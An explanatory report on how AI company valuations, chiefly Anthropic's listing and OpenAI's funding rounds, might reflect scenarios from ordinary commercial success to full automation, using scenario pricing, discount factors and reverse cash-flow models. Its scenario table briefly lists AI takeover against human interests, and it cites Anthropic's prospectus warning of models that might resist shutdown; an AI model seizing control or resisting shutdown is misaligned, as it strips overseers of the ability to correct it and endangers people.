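# Which future scenarios are priced into the valuations of AI companies

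## What does it mean for a future to be priced in?

An event is "priced in" when an asset's price already reflects it, so the price would change little if the event happened as expected. Traders mostly use the phrase for modest, near-term events, such as an interest rate cut or a good quarter's earnings. Economists have recently asked the same question about much larger possibilities, such as artificial intelligence someday doing most paid work, speeding up science, lengthening human lives or escaping human control. Investors who take these possibilities seriously should already be paying either more or less for the assets that would be affected.

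The question applies most directly to the companies developing the most capable AI systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after a share sale that valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its rival OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was negotiating in October to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Peterson's *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026).

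A $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic does not have to imply a break in economic history. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic projected revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, and that bankers and investors were valuing the company as a multiple of forecast revenue. A valuation of $1.5 trillion is between 7.5 and 8 times that projection. Someone who trusts the projection can defend this multiple with ordinary arguments about growth and profit margins.

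The same price could also reflect a mediocre business forecast, with most of the value coming from a small chance that AI remakes the economy. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, is compatible with this reading. In it, Anthropic describes leaps in curing diseases and higher productivity in every sector, as Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes a passage on economic disruption "greater in magnitude" than earlier technologies brought. Anthropic also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might "resist shutdown", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Outsiders cannot observe which of these futures the buyers of the shares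 had in mind, and Peterson, who works through the public documents of both companies, concedes that they cannot establish what investors expected.

### The scenarios

In this report, a scenario is one possible course of the future, with a probability and a payoff to shareholders. Six scenarios cover most of the debate.

| Scenario | What happens | What shareholders would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial failure | The company never earns enough to repay its investors, because rivals undercut it or its costs stay too high | Little or nothing |
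| Ordinary success | The company becomes a very large, profitable seller of software and services in an economy that otherwise grows much as before | Profits like those of today's largest technology companies |
| Full labour automation | AI and robots can do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people | Possibly enormous sums, if the owners of AI keep the gains |
| Rapid scientific progress | AI compresses decades of research into a few years | A great deal if the company owns part of the discoveries, much less if it only sells access to its models |
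| Radical life extension | Medicine slows or reverses ageing enough to add decades of healthy life | The same question of ownership, with a change in how long people save for |
| AI takeover | AI systems gain control of resources against human interests, with or without human extinction | Probably nothing that a human could spend |

Economists often use one term for several of these futures. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) defines transformative AI as technology with a large and sustained impact on living standards, particularly through consumption or the risk of human extinction. That definition includes both the best and the worst futures, which matters when interpreting interest rates.

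The scenarios also overlap. Full automation would include the automation of research, and a takeover could follow a period of rapid scientific progress. Any calculation therefore requires dividing the future into mutually exclusive scenarios, such as "full automation under human control" and "full automation, then takeover". It also helps to separate the payoff to shareholders from the welfare of everyone else, because full automation could ruin many workers while making shareholders rich, and a developer could go bankrupt because competition had made excellent AI nearly free.

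### Price as a sum over scenarios

Let p be the probability of each scenario and V the value today of everything shareholders would receive in it, after marking future money down for the wait. The price of the company is then

P = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₙVₙ

Suppose an investor gives Anthropic a 75% chance of becoming worth $2 trillion and a 25% chance of becoming worthless. The expected value is 0.75 × $2 trillion, or $1.5 trillion. Another investor thinks the business is overrated. She gives it an 80% chance of being worth $0.5 trillion, an 11% chance of being worth $10 trillion in an economic revolution, and a 9% chance of becoming worthless. Her expected value is $0.4 trillion plus $1.1 trillion, also $1.5 trillion. Both would pay the listing price, even though they disagree about which futures are likely.

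Investors' beliefs therefore cannot be inferred from one price, because infinitely many combinations of probabilities and payoffs add up to $1.5 trillion. That price is also compatible with a high probability of disaster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI goes very badly at 25% in September 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. If every one of those bad outcomes left shareholders with nothing (a strong assumption, since his category included severe misuse and social upheaval), the remaining outcomes would only need to be worth $2 trillion on average to justify a price of $1.5 trillion.

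The example also shows that "priced in" is a matter of degree. For the investor who counts on a revolution, that scenario accounts for 73% of the price. If the revolution arrived, the price would still rise to almost seven times its current level, because it reflects only the 11% chance she gave that scenario.

This gives a way to tell the two sets of beliefs apart. Suppose news moves one percentage point of probability from the modest business to the revolution. The investor who counts on a revolution should pay $95 billion more, a rise of about 6%. The investor who values an ordinary business leaves the revolution out of her calculation, so the news changes her valuation only if it also changes her view of the business. How prices react to AI news therefore contains information that the level of prices does not, which is why several of the studies discussed later look at what happened around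 the release of new models.

### Believed and risk-adjusted probabilities

Investors value an extra dollar more in some futures than in others, a difference left out so far. The dollar matters more to someone who has lost her job than to someone whose income has doubled. For the same reason, people pay more for home insurance than the expected loss, because the money arrives when they need it.

In financial theory, the stochastic discount factor is the weight investors give to a dollar in each future state. Campbell's *Empirical Asset Pricing* (2014) derives it from a hypothetical security that pays $1 if a particular state occurs and nothing otherwise. If that security's price is q and the state's probability is π, the discount factor in that state is M = q/π, the price paid per unit of probability. The price of any asset is then the sum over all states of π × M × X, where X is what the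 asset pays in that state. For an investor who plans sensibly, M also equals the value of an extra dollar of consumption in that state relative to an extra dollar today, discounted for impatience. M is therefore higher in states where people expect to be poorer.

Suppose everyone thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI breakthrough next year. A safe bond that pays $1 next year whether or not it happens costs 98 cents today, an interest rate of about 2%. Suppose also that after a breakthrough, AI would do much of the investors' own work and leave them poorer, so they value a dollar in that case three times as highly as a dollar otherwise. To match the bond price, a dollar must then have a weight of 2.45 if the breakthrough happens and about 0.82 if it doesn't. A claim that pays $1 only if the breakthrough happens therefore costs 0.10 × 2.45, or 24.5 cents, and a claim that pays $1 only if it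 doesn't costs the remaining 73.5 cents.

An analyst who sees only these prices might divide each by 98 cents so that they add up to one, then read the results as probabilities. She would conclude that investors see a 25% chance of a breakthrough, although every investor believes the chance is 10%. If a breakthrough would instead make investors richer, so that they value a dollar after one only a third as highly as a dollar without one, the same procedure gives 3.6%.

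| | Breakthrough makes investors poorer | Breakthrough makes investors richer |
|---|---|---|
| Believed probability of breakthrough | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on a dollar in the breakthrough | 2.45 | 0.35 |
| Weight on a dollar otherwise | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| Price of $1 paid only in the breakthrough | 24.5 cents | 3.5 cents |
| Probability read from prices | 25% | 3.6% |
| Price of an AI share that pays $10 in the breakthrough, $1 otherwise | $3.19 | $1.30 |

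The last row is the one that matters for AI companies. Beliefs and payoffs are the same in both columns, but the share costs about two and a half times as much when investors fear the breakthrough, because they buy it partly as insurance.

A weight of three is not unusually high for this literature. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models a sudden advance in AI that cuts the typical household's consumption by a quarter, and gives the household a risk aversion of 4, which implies a weight of about 3.2. According to Chen's preface, an AI system generated the paper's main text, so the figure is best taken as an illustration. The weight can also fall to zero, since, as Andrews and Farboodi point out, human investors have no use for money paid out after human extinction.

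Financial engineers call the 25% and the 3.6% "risk-neutral" probabilities and routinely use them to price options and other derivatives. They work well for that purpose, but they are not beliefs, and *Misspecified Recovery* (Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman, 2014) shows that prices alone cannot reveal beliefs. In the example above, an analyst can observe two prices, one for each state, which give her two equations. These are not enough to determine three unknowns: the probability of a breakthrough (which fixes the probability of its absence) and the two weights.

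To get around this, Ross proposed in 2013 a set of assumptions under which an analyst could recover the true probabilities. Borovička and colleagues show that his method works only if the discount factor has no martingale component, meaning a part in which shocks never fade. In their reading, the evidence on asset prices points to a substantial one. A permanent leap in living standards, or a permanent loss of wages, looks like the kind of shock the method has to rule out.

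The more usual remedy is to estimate the probabilities from history. An economist with a century of data on recessions can estimate how often they occur, then use prices to find the weights. There is no record of economies going through full automation, so the probabilities of the more extreme scenarios have to come from surveys, forecasting platforms, or assumptions.

"The beliefs of the market" is a simplification. Campbell notes that when investors disagree, the price of each state equals, for each investor, his probability of that state multiplied by the weight he puts on an extra dollar in it. An optimist about AI buys more claims that pay in the breakthrough. Those claims would make him rich in that state, so he puts less weight on a further dollar there, and he stops buying when his probability times his weight equals the price. A pessimist stops at the same price with a lower probability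 and a higher weight. The probability read from the price may be one that neither of them holds.

### The joint-hypothesis problem

Any reading of a price depends on a model of how investors turn beliefs into prices. Eugene Fama made a similar point about testing whether markets are efficient, meaning that prices fully reflect the available information. In an interview published by Walker, *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, he says one cannot claim that markets are efficient "unless you take a stance on what the price should be". Any test of efficiency therefore also tests the pricing model that supplied the benchmark. In *My Life in Finance*, Fama counts this joint-hypothesis problem as a central point of his 1970 review of the subject.

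Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* describes the standard example. The capital asset pricing model holds that a share's expected return depends only on how strongly the share moves with the whole market. Researchers found returns that did not fit the model. Either investors had mispriced the shares, or the model described risk poorly, or both, and researchers could not tell from the data which was true.

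This problem is severe for AI shares. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, measure "residual exuberance" as the gap between an asset's price and the value a model assigns to it. They warn that a large gap does not prove a bubble, because the model may have left something out. In the earlier example, an analyst who considers only the modest business and the chance that the company ends up worth nothing will value Anthropic at $0.4 trillion and call a price of $1.5 trillion a bubble. Adding one scenario with an 11% chance closes the gap. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and justify any price by choosing unlikely but lucrative scenarios.

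Prices are still useful. Campbell calls the joint hypothesis as much an opportunity as a problem, since a researcher who assumes that investors are rational can use prices to estimate the unknown parts of the model. An investor's discount factor also has to price everything she trades freely, which somewhat limits the possible explanations of AI share prices. An explanation that needs investors to expect explosive growth, for example, also has implications for bonds, which can be checked against bond prices.

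### What each kind of evidence can separate

In the two-state table, the safe bond costs 98 cents in both columns because its price depends only on the sum of the two state prices, not on how that sum is divided. The share price differs between the columns, but you can use it to work out the state prices only if you already know that the share pays $10 in one state and $1 in the other. Nobody knows the payoffs of real companies, and their share prices reflect both the payoffs and the discount factor. Andrews and Farboodi give this as their reason for studying US government bonds. A bond's payment is fixed, so a change in its price reflects only a change in the discount factor.

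Bond yields are ambiguous too, because a high real interest rate (the rate after inflation) might mean that investors expect either a boom or a catastrophe. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today, and so do people who doubt they will be alive then. Rates must rise to get either group to save. Greater uncertainty about future income lowers the real rate by encouraging people to save. Share prices can help distinguish a boom from extinction, because shareholders may profit from a boom but not from extinction.

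Investment is a third source. A company that builds a data centre profits only if customers pay to use it, so its spending reflects what its managers expect, and they may know things about demand that bond traders do not. Andrews and Farboodi cite Wachter and Wachter (2026), who infer from the spending of large US technology firms and from industry forecasts that expected economic growth is high and very uncertain. That inference also requires a model, and we cannot tell from expected growth alone who will receive the gains.

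### Claims on different parts of the future

"AI valuations" is a loose phrase for prices of several different things, and a scenario can be good for one and bad for another.

The price in a private funding round comes from a single negotiation with a few investors. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation from March 2026 is its $730 billion valuation before the round plus $122 billion of committed money. Peterson gives two reasons not to treat such a figure as the value of the business. First, the new investors often hold preferred shares, which may carry protections that other shares lack, so multiplying their price by the total number of shares can overstate what the company is worth. In the sum over scenarios, a protected share may still pay something in a failure that leaves ordinary shares worthless. Second, some of the investors also sell computing services to the company they are funding,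 and may accept a high share price because they earn money from those sales. Ordinary savers cannot buy at these prices, and Chen's model depends on that restriction.

A listed developer has a public price that anyone can trade on, which removes some of these distortions and adds noise. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. According to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, they touched $73.85 on 25 November and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December. To justify that rise only by shifting probability from the modest business to the revolution, the investor who counts on a revolution would have had to double its probability, from about 9% to about 18%, in eight days. It seems more likely that much of the movement had nothing to do with the distant future.

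Chip makers collect their money earlier. Wang and Chen report that Nvidia took in $75.2 billion from data centres in the first quarter of its fiscal year 2027. It keeps that revenue whether or not the buyers earn a return on the chips. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) traces the value of semiconductor firms to physical bottlenecks, since few companies can design or make the most advanced chips and hopes for AI in general therefore turn into demand for their products. The value of their shares depends largely on the continued building of AI systems. They would do poorly if AI transformed the economy using far fewer chips.

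Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent out computing power, and AI is only one of their businesses. Part of their AI income comes from AI developers. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times. Amazon's shareholders benefit from that contract even if Anthropic's shareholders never see a profit, so long as Anthropic can pay its bills. Shareholders in Google, Microsoft and Nvidia would also have an indirect stake in Anthropic, because those companies were among the ones due to buy its shares in private placements alongside the listing.

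Professional investors trade on the differences. According to WGCU, Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital was an early investor in Anthropic, said three days before the listing that Altimeter had trimmed its holdings in AI infrastructure. He called the offering one of the best ways to invest in AI applications. That looks like a bet on which companies will collect the income from AI, and an investor could make it with almost any view of how far AI will advance.

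## How much must Anthropic and OpenAI earn to justify their valuations?

Investors value both developers at many times their yearly revenue, so a buyer of the shares is mostly paying for future sales. An analyst can calculate from the share price how large those sales would have to become. The result depends far more on several assumptions about the future than on the starting level of revenue.

### The latest prices and accounts

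Anthropic's public offering eventually totaled 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to its closing notice (Anthropic, 2026). The shares ended their first day of trading at $97.17 (CNA, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*) and closed at $121.04 on 3 December (UA.News, *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*).

Anthropic's market value at a given share price depends on which shares are counted. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) lists about 13.2 billion existing shares after the sale, worth $1.1 trillion at $83. The "fully diluted" value of $1.5 trillion also includes 1.77 billion employee options, 1.07 billion shares that staff have yet to earn, and 2.05 billion shares set aside for future grants. Freedom Bunker is a weak source, but its share counts match the two totals that Reuters reported.

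Some published values differ because they count different shares. For the close of Anthropic's first day of trading, CNA reported a value of about $1.75 trillion and the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) reported $1.28 trillion, and both were right. The $1.63 trillion that CNA reported in early December counts only existing shares. Calculated the same way as the $1.5 trillion figure, Anthropic's value was by then about $2.2 trillion.

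Anthropic's run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, reached $81 billion at the end of October, according to the Reuters report in Prothom Alo, *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second quarter. Growth had slowed from roughly 140% in the second quarter, a figure implied by the half-year total in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

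The net loss, $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, is much bigger but much less informative, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge on notes that holders can convert into shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the value of what it owes these holders also rises, and it must record the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, which total nearly $900 billion, are a bigger concern. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that more than $70 billion falls due within twelve months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and a further $450 billion by 2045. The first year's payments equal about 86% of revenue at the October run rate. Anthropic has to keep growing, or draw on its cash, to pay for capacity it has already ordered.

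OpenAI sought as much as $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, but by 12 November it had reportedly raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. The new valuation is still 47% above March's $852 billion. OpenAI's third-quarter accounts look worse than Anthropic's. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, relaying CNBC, reports revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding another $2.6 billion in share-based pay.

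| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion at listing, about $2.2 trillion on 3 December (both fully diluted) | $1.25 trillion in November |
| Third-quarter revenue | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth on the second quarter | 47% | About 50% |
| Third-quarter operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion, before pay in shares |
| Valuation divided by four times third-quarter revenue | 22 (at listing) | 31 |

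### Reverse cash-flow valuation

An ordinary valuation begins with a forecast of revenue and ends with a price. Reverse cash-flow valuation begins with the price and solves for the revenue. Peterson assumes that revenue grows at a constant rate for ten years, from a known starting level to an unknown final one. He multiplies each year's revenue by a free-cash-flow margin, the share left after operating costs, taxes and investment, and marks the result down to today's value. He then adds a terminal value for everything after year ten, and looks for the final revenue at which the total equals the company's valuation:

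λP = Σ [Rₜ × mₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ] + q × R_T × m_T × (1 + g) / [(r − g) × (1 + r)ᵀ]

The sum Σ runs over the years t = 1 to T. In year t, revenue is Rₜ = R₀ × (R_T / R₀)^(t/T) and the margin is mₜ = m₀ + (m_T − m₀) × t/T.

| Symbol | Meaning | Peterson's reference value |
|---|---|---|
| P | Valuation of the company's shares | $852 billion (OpenAI), $965 billion (Anthropic) |
| λ | Share of P that the business itself has to justify | 1 |
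| R₀ | Yearly revenue at the start | $24 billion (OpenAI), $47 billion (Anthropic) |
| R_T | Revenue in the final year, the unknown | Solved for |
| T | Number of years forecast separately | 10 |
| m₀, m_T | Free-cash-flow margin at the start and in the final year | −10%, 25% |
| r | Discount rate | 15% |
| g | Growth of cash flow after year T | 2% |
| q | Share of the terminal value that counts | 1 |

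To justify their valuations in the spring 2026 funding rounds, under the reference values, OpenAI needs revenue of $1.321 trillion in year ten and Anthropic needs $1.469 trillion. OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by 49% a year and Anthropic's by 41%. With a discount rate of 10% and a final margin of 40%, the required revenues drop to $347 billion for OpenAI and $386 billion for Anthropic.

Lowering the discount rate reduces the requirement more than raising the margin does. Peterson finds that the lower rate alone brings Anthropic's requirement down to $638 billion, while the higher margin alone brings it down to $879 billion. The rate affects the terminal value in two ways. A dollar received in year ten is worth 39 cents today at a 10% rate, but 25 cents at 15%. A lower rate also increases the year-ten value of a cash flow that grows by 2% a year forever. Together, these effects make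 each dollar of year-ten cash flow add about two and a half times as much to the terminal value at 10% as at 15%.

Peterson also changes other assumptions:

| Case | OpenAI, year ten | Anthropic, year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | $1.321 trillion | $1.469 trillion |
| 10% discount rate and 40% margin | $0.347 trillion | $0.386 trillion |
| Cash flow negative for five years and zero in the sixth | $1.440 trillion | $1.634 trillion |
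| Only half the terminal value counts (q = 0.5) | $2.168 trillion | $2.389 trillion |
| Business has to justify only 75% of the valuation (λ = 0.75) | $0.982 trillion | $1.090 trillion |

Roughly three quarters of the value in the reference case comes from cash flows after year ten, so five years of losses reduce the valuation less than doubts about profits in the late 2030s and beyond. A buyer therefore has to believe the company will still be highly profitable long after its current models are obsolete. Doubling the starting revenue lowers the requirement by only 2% to 3%.

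Early losses can still raise the year-ten requirement if they are large enough. In the reference path, OpenAI generates a net $14.6 billion over its first five years, but the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI projected a $278 billion deficit for 2026 to 2030. When Peterson puts a deficit of that size into the first five years, the requirement rises to $1.632 trillion.

The assumed margins are also demanding. Peterson compares them with those of two established companies. ServiceNow, which sells business software by subscription, turned 34.5% of its 2025 revenue into cash after buying property and equipment, and the consulting firm Accenture turned 15.6%. If pay in shares counts as a cost, the figures fall to 19.7% and 12.6%. The 25% margin assumed for the AI developers is higher than both companies' figures on this stricter measure, and the 40% margin is higher on either measure. The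 comparison is rough because his margin treats interest and taxes differently.

Selling more subscriptions would not be enough to justify OpenAI's valuation. Peterson estimates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring in $52.8 billion a year. OpenAI would need customers who pay by usage to bring in about another $295 billion in the favourable case and $1.269 trillion in the reference case. Advertising, a share in scientific discoveries or other sources could supply part of this additional revenue.

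### Solving the equation for the listing price

Peterson wrote in October, before the listing. For the calculations below, we put the $1.5 trillion listing valuation and the $81 billion run rate into his equation and kept his other reference values. With these inputs, Anthropic needs revenue of $2.28 trillion in year ten to justify that valuation.

| Year | Revenue | Margin | Free cash flow | Value today |
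|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $113 billion | −6.5% | −$7 billion | −$6 billion |
| 5 | $429 billion | 7.5% | $32 billion | $16 billion |
| 10 | $2,275 billion | 25% | $569 billion | $141 billion |
| All ten years | | | | $397 billion |
| After year 10 | | | | $1,103 billion |

The last two rows add up to the listing valuation. Changing the discount rate and the final margin gives four versions of what a buyer at $83 needed to believe:

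| Discount rate | Margin in year ten | Revenue needed in year ten | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | $2.28 trillion | 40% |
| 15% | 40% | $1.36 trillion | 33% |
| 10% | 25% | $0.99 trillion | 28% |
| 10% | 40% | $0.60 trillion | 22% |

At the 3 December price, the top row becomes $3.4 trillion and the bottom row about $0.89 trillion. For OpenAI, the corresponding figures are $1.93 trillion and $0.51 trillion, based on a valuation of $1.25 trillion and starting revenue of $40 billion (four times its third-quarter revenue). These figures are too favorable to OpenAI because they assume a starting margin of −10%, while its recent operating losses exceed its revenue.

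Nvidia has averaged growth of more than 40% a year for a decade, but from a much smaller base. Its revenue rose from about $5 billion in its 2016 fiscal year to the $215 billion that the venture investor Tunguz cites, or about 46% a year. Anthropic would start with sixteen times as much revenue as Nvidia did. Amazon started larger than Nvidia and grew by about 27% a year, from $34 billion in 2010 to $386 billion in 2020. In the top row, Anthropic would end up with more than three times the current sales of Walmart or Amazon, each at roughly $700 billion a year. In the bottom row, Anthropic would grow more slowly than Amazon did in that decade and end up with less revenue than Amazon has today.

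Anthropic would find it harder to sustain its growth after 2028 than to reach the revenue required by then. On the path in the top row, it would take in about $170 billion in 2028, less than the $190 billion to $200 billion it has projected. After reaching its projection, it would still have to grow by more than 35% a year for almost eight more years. Investors would therefore learn little about whether the most demanding case is realistic if Anthropic met its 2028 forecast.

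History is also a poor guide to Anthropic's growth. Tunguz notes that ServiceNow took 20 years to reach $10 billion in annual revenue and Shopify took 18, while Anthropic took less than four. Investors' forecasts have been too low as well. *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030* (Newcomer, 2026) includes slides that Coatue, an Anthropic investor, showed to prospective backers in January. Coatue expected Anthropic to end 2026 with a run rate of $30 billion. By October the run rate was nearly three times that, and by December Anthropic's fully diluted valuation had passed the $1.995 trillion Coatue had projected for 2030.

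### Why headline valuations mislead

Peterson's λ allows for the gap between a headline valuation and the value of the business. Part of that gap is cash, which shareholders own along with the business. *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash at $114 billion before the offering, and the company raised about $118 billion more, before fees, by selling shares to the public and to its partners. Another $170 billion of the $1.5 trillion valuation is for shares reserved for grants that Anthropic has not made.

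Subtracting the cash and the reserved shares from the valuation leaves a business that has to be worth about $1.1 trillion. The year-ten requirement drops from $2.28 trillion to $1.65 trillion in the demanding case, and from $0.60 trillion to $0.43 trillion in the favourable one. Subtracting all the reserved shares is probably too generous, since Anthropic will hand out many of them as pay, at the other shareholders' expense.

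For OpenAI, the correction comes more from preferred shares, which SoftBank received for the $30 billion it agreed to invest in February. The latest price also comes from investors who bought only about 1.2% of the company. Outside investors can also hold prior claims on parts of the business. Peterson cites an Axios report that backers of OpenAI's majority-owned deployment company, which helps customers install AI systems, were promised a minimum return of 17.5%. Too few of the terms are public to calculate how much all this takes away from ordinary shareholders.

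Anthropic also has investors who are suppliers. The memory-chip makers Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung joined its May round, according to Singh in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion and this brings it $10 billion of orders it would not otherwise have won, on which it earns a $5 billion profit. If the shares turn out to be worth half what it paid, the chip maker breaks even, while an investor with nothing to sell would lose $5 billion.

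The price-to-revenue ratios of Anthropic and OpenAI can be compared only approximately, because AI developers reportedly differ in how they count sales made through cloud companies' marketplaces. These sales made up 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and the cloud companies kept about 16% of them as fees. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the fee as an expense (gross accounting). A company that counted only what it received (net accounting) would report $84 of revenue on a $100 sale, but the same profit. A $25 profit would therefore be a 25% margin under gross accounting and about 30% under net accounting. Peterson found too little public information to convert the developers' figures to the same accounting method.

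Buyers of Anthropic's shares also get very little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects, so its directors could lawfully give up revenue for safety. Peterson's equation has no term for this, so a buyer who thinks this is likely has to assume a lower margin or slower growth.

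### An independent valuation

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, published a valuation of $1.475 trillion for Anthropic two days after the company filed its prospectus, before bankers had set a price range. He used the usual method, which starts with revenue and derives a price from it.

Damodaran divides the market into cheap models, often open-source, with operating margins of about 10%, and premium models with margins close to 40%. He assumes Anthropic earns three quarters of its revenue from premium models, which gives a margin of 32.5%, and lowers this to 27.5% to account for the cost of regulation. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation*, he also assumes revenue of $1 trillion in 2036, $3 of extra revenue for each dollar invested, and a cost of capital (his discount rate) of 9.74%.

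Damodaran's forecast of $1 trillion in revenue in year ten is close to the $0.99 trillion that Peterson's equation requires to justify the listing price, given a discount rate of 10% and a final margin of 25%. The match is partly a coincidence, because Damodaran's operating margin is measured before tax and investment and Peterson's margin after them. Still, the discount rate explains most of the gap between Damodaran's $1 trillion and the $2.28 trillion of the demanding case.

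Readers' estimates, posted in an online spreadsheet and on social media, centred on about $1 trillion. Their most common objection was also that the 9.74% discount rate is too low for a company with such large commitments and uncertain prospects. According to NDTV Profit's *'You Are Not Entitled To...'*, Damodaran replied that critics should challenge his business assumptions instead of arbitrarily raising the discount rate.

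There is a good argument for stating the risk of failure as a separate probability instead of including it in the discount rate. Suppose an investor would accept 10% a year if Anthropic were certain to survive, but sees a constant 4.3% chance each year that it fails and becomes worthless. She gets about the same valuation whether she weights the cash flows by the chance of survival and discounts them at 10%, or assumes survival and discounts them at 15%. Her assumption implies a 36% chance of failure over ten years, which other people can dispute if she states it openly. The risk is harder to see and easier to count twice when it is included in the discount rate.

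Damodaran later lowered his estimate to about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share, to allow for higher computing costs and more regulation. He treats the computing leases as nearly $500 billion of debt. His new estimate is close to the offer price. "It terrifies me that I'm so close to a banker's price," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*.

*Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (Phalippou, 2026) argues that the inputs to valuation models usually matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody knows what the AI industry will look like in five years. This is a fair criticism of any single estimate, but it applies less to a reverse valuation, which shows what a buyer would have to believe to accept the price and leaves her to judge whether she believes it.

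Damodaran's range of valuations supports Phalippou's point about inputs. If revenue is only $200 billion in 2036, margins are near those of the mass market and computing power is scarce, the equity is worth minus $373 billion and the company does not survive. If revenue is $1.5 trillion, with a 40% margin, cheaper computing and a lower cost of capital, the company is worth $4.04 trillion. Shareholders cannot lose more than they put in, so the bad case counts as zero for them. An investor who thought only these two cases were possible would therefore pay $1.5 trillion if she gave the good one a 37% chance.

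Even the middle case assumes some economic disruption. Damodaran's $1 trillion of revenue depends on a market for AI products of at least $5 trillion, and he expects the market to grow that large because the most powerful models will displace highly paid office workers.

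## Do the valuations assume that AI will replace most human labour?

The revenue that Anthropic and OpenAI need is very large for software companies but small compared with total wages worldwide, so they could justify their valuations without replacing most workers. It is less clear whether they could do so without replacing a large minority of office workers, and this depends on the same assumptions about discount rates and profit margins as the revenue estimates.

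### Required revenue and the value of work

Amodei has described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) treats this as 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, the paper's average for cognitive work. They would add about $52 trillion a year to output. The world produced $118 trillion last year, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

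Peterson finds that to justify their spring 2026 valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic together need $2.79 trillion of revenue in year ten in the demanding case (a 15% discount rate and a 25% margin) and $733 billion in the favourable case (a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin). These sums are about 5% and 1.4% of $52 trillion. Investors have since paid more. At Anthropic's listing price and OpenAI's November valuation, the combined revenue needed is $4.21 trillion in the demanding case and $1.11 trillion in the favourable one.

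Actual wages are a less speculative benchmark. US employers pay roughly $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries, according to the national accounts. The International Labour Organization estimates that workers, including the self-employed, receive about 52% of world income, or roughly $61 trillion.

| Combined revenue needed in year ten | Share of US wages ($13 trillion) | Share of Amodei's added output ($52 trillion) | Share of world labour income ($61 trillion) |
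|---|---|---|---|
| $0.73 trillion (spring, favourable) | 6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| $2.79 trillion (spring, demanding) | 21% | 5% | 5% |
| $1.11 trillion (autumn, favourable) | 9% | 2% | 2% |
| $4.21 trillion (autumn, demanding) | 32% | 8% | 7% |

The table compares revenue in the mid-2030s with today's wages, which overstates the shares. If labour income grows by 4% a year, the shares fall by about a third.

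A more important problem is that a dollar of AI revenue can replace several dollars of wages, because an employer replaces a worker with AI only if the AI costs less. If developers charge a quarter of the wage, $4.21 trillion of revenue from replacing workers means that AI does work for which people now earn about $17 trillion. That is more than the US wage bill and 28% of the world's labour income. At the same price, AI in the favourable case would do about $4.4 trillion of work, or 7% of the world's labour income. Neither figure is close to most human labour, but replacing the larger amount would be a huge upheaval.

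### Wages as an addressable market

Companies that sell shares often publish a "total addressable market", an estimate of all the money they could conceivably compete for. Software companies used to calculate it by multiplying the number of potential customers by what each might spend, but AI companies have started to base it on the value of the work their products could do.

In August, Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth 30 trillion* (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic would estimate its market from the full range of work its models could complete, from drafting legal documents to writing and reviewing code. The estimate had grown by October, when Anthropic valued knowledge workers' 2025 output at more than $40 trillion in its prospectus, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market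 Opportunity*.

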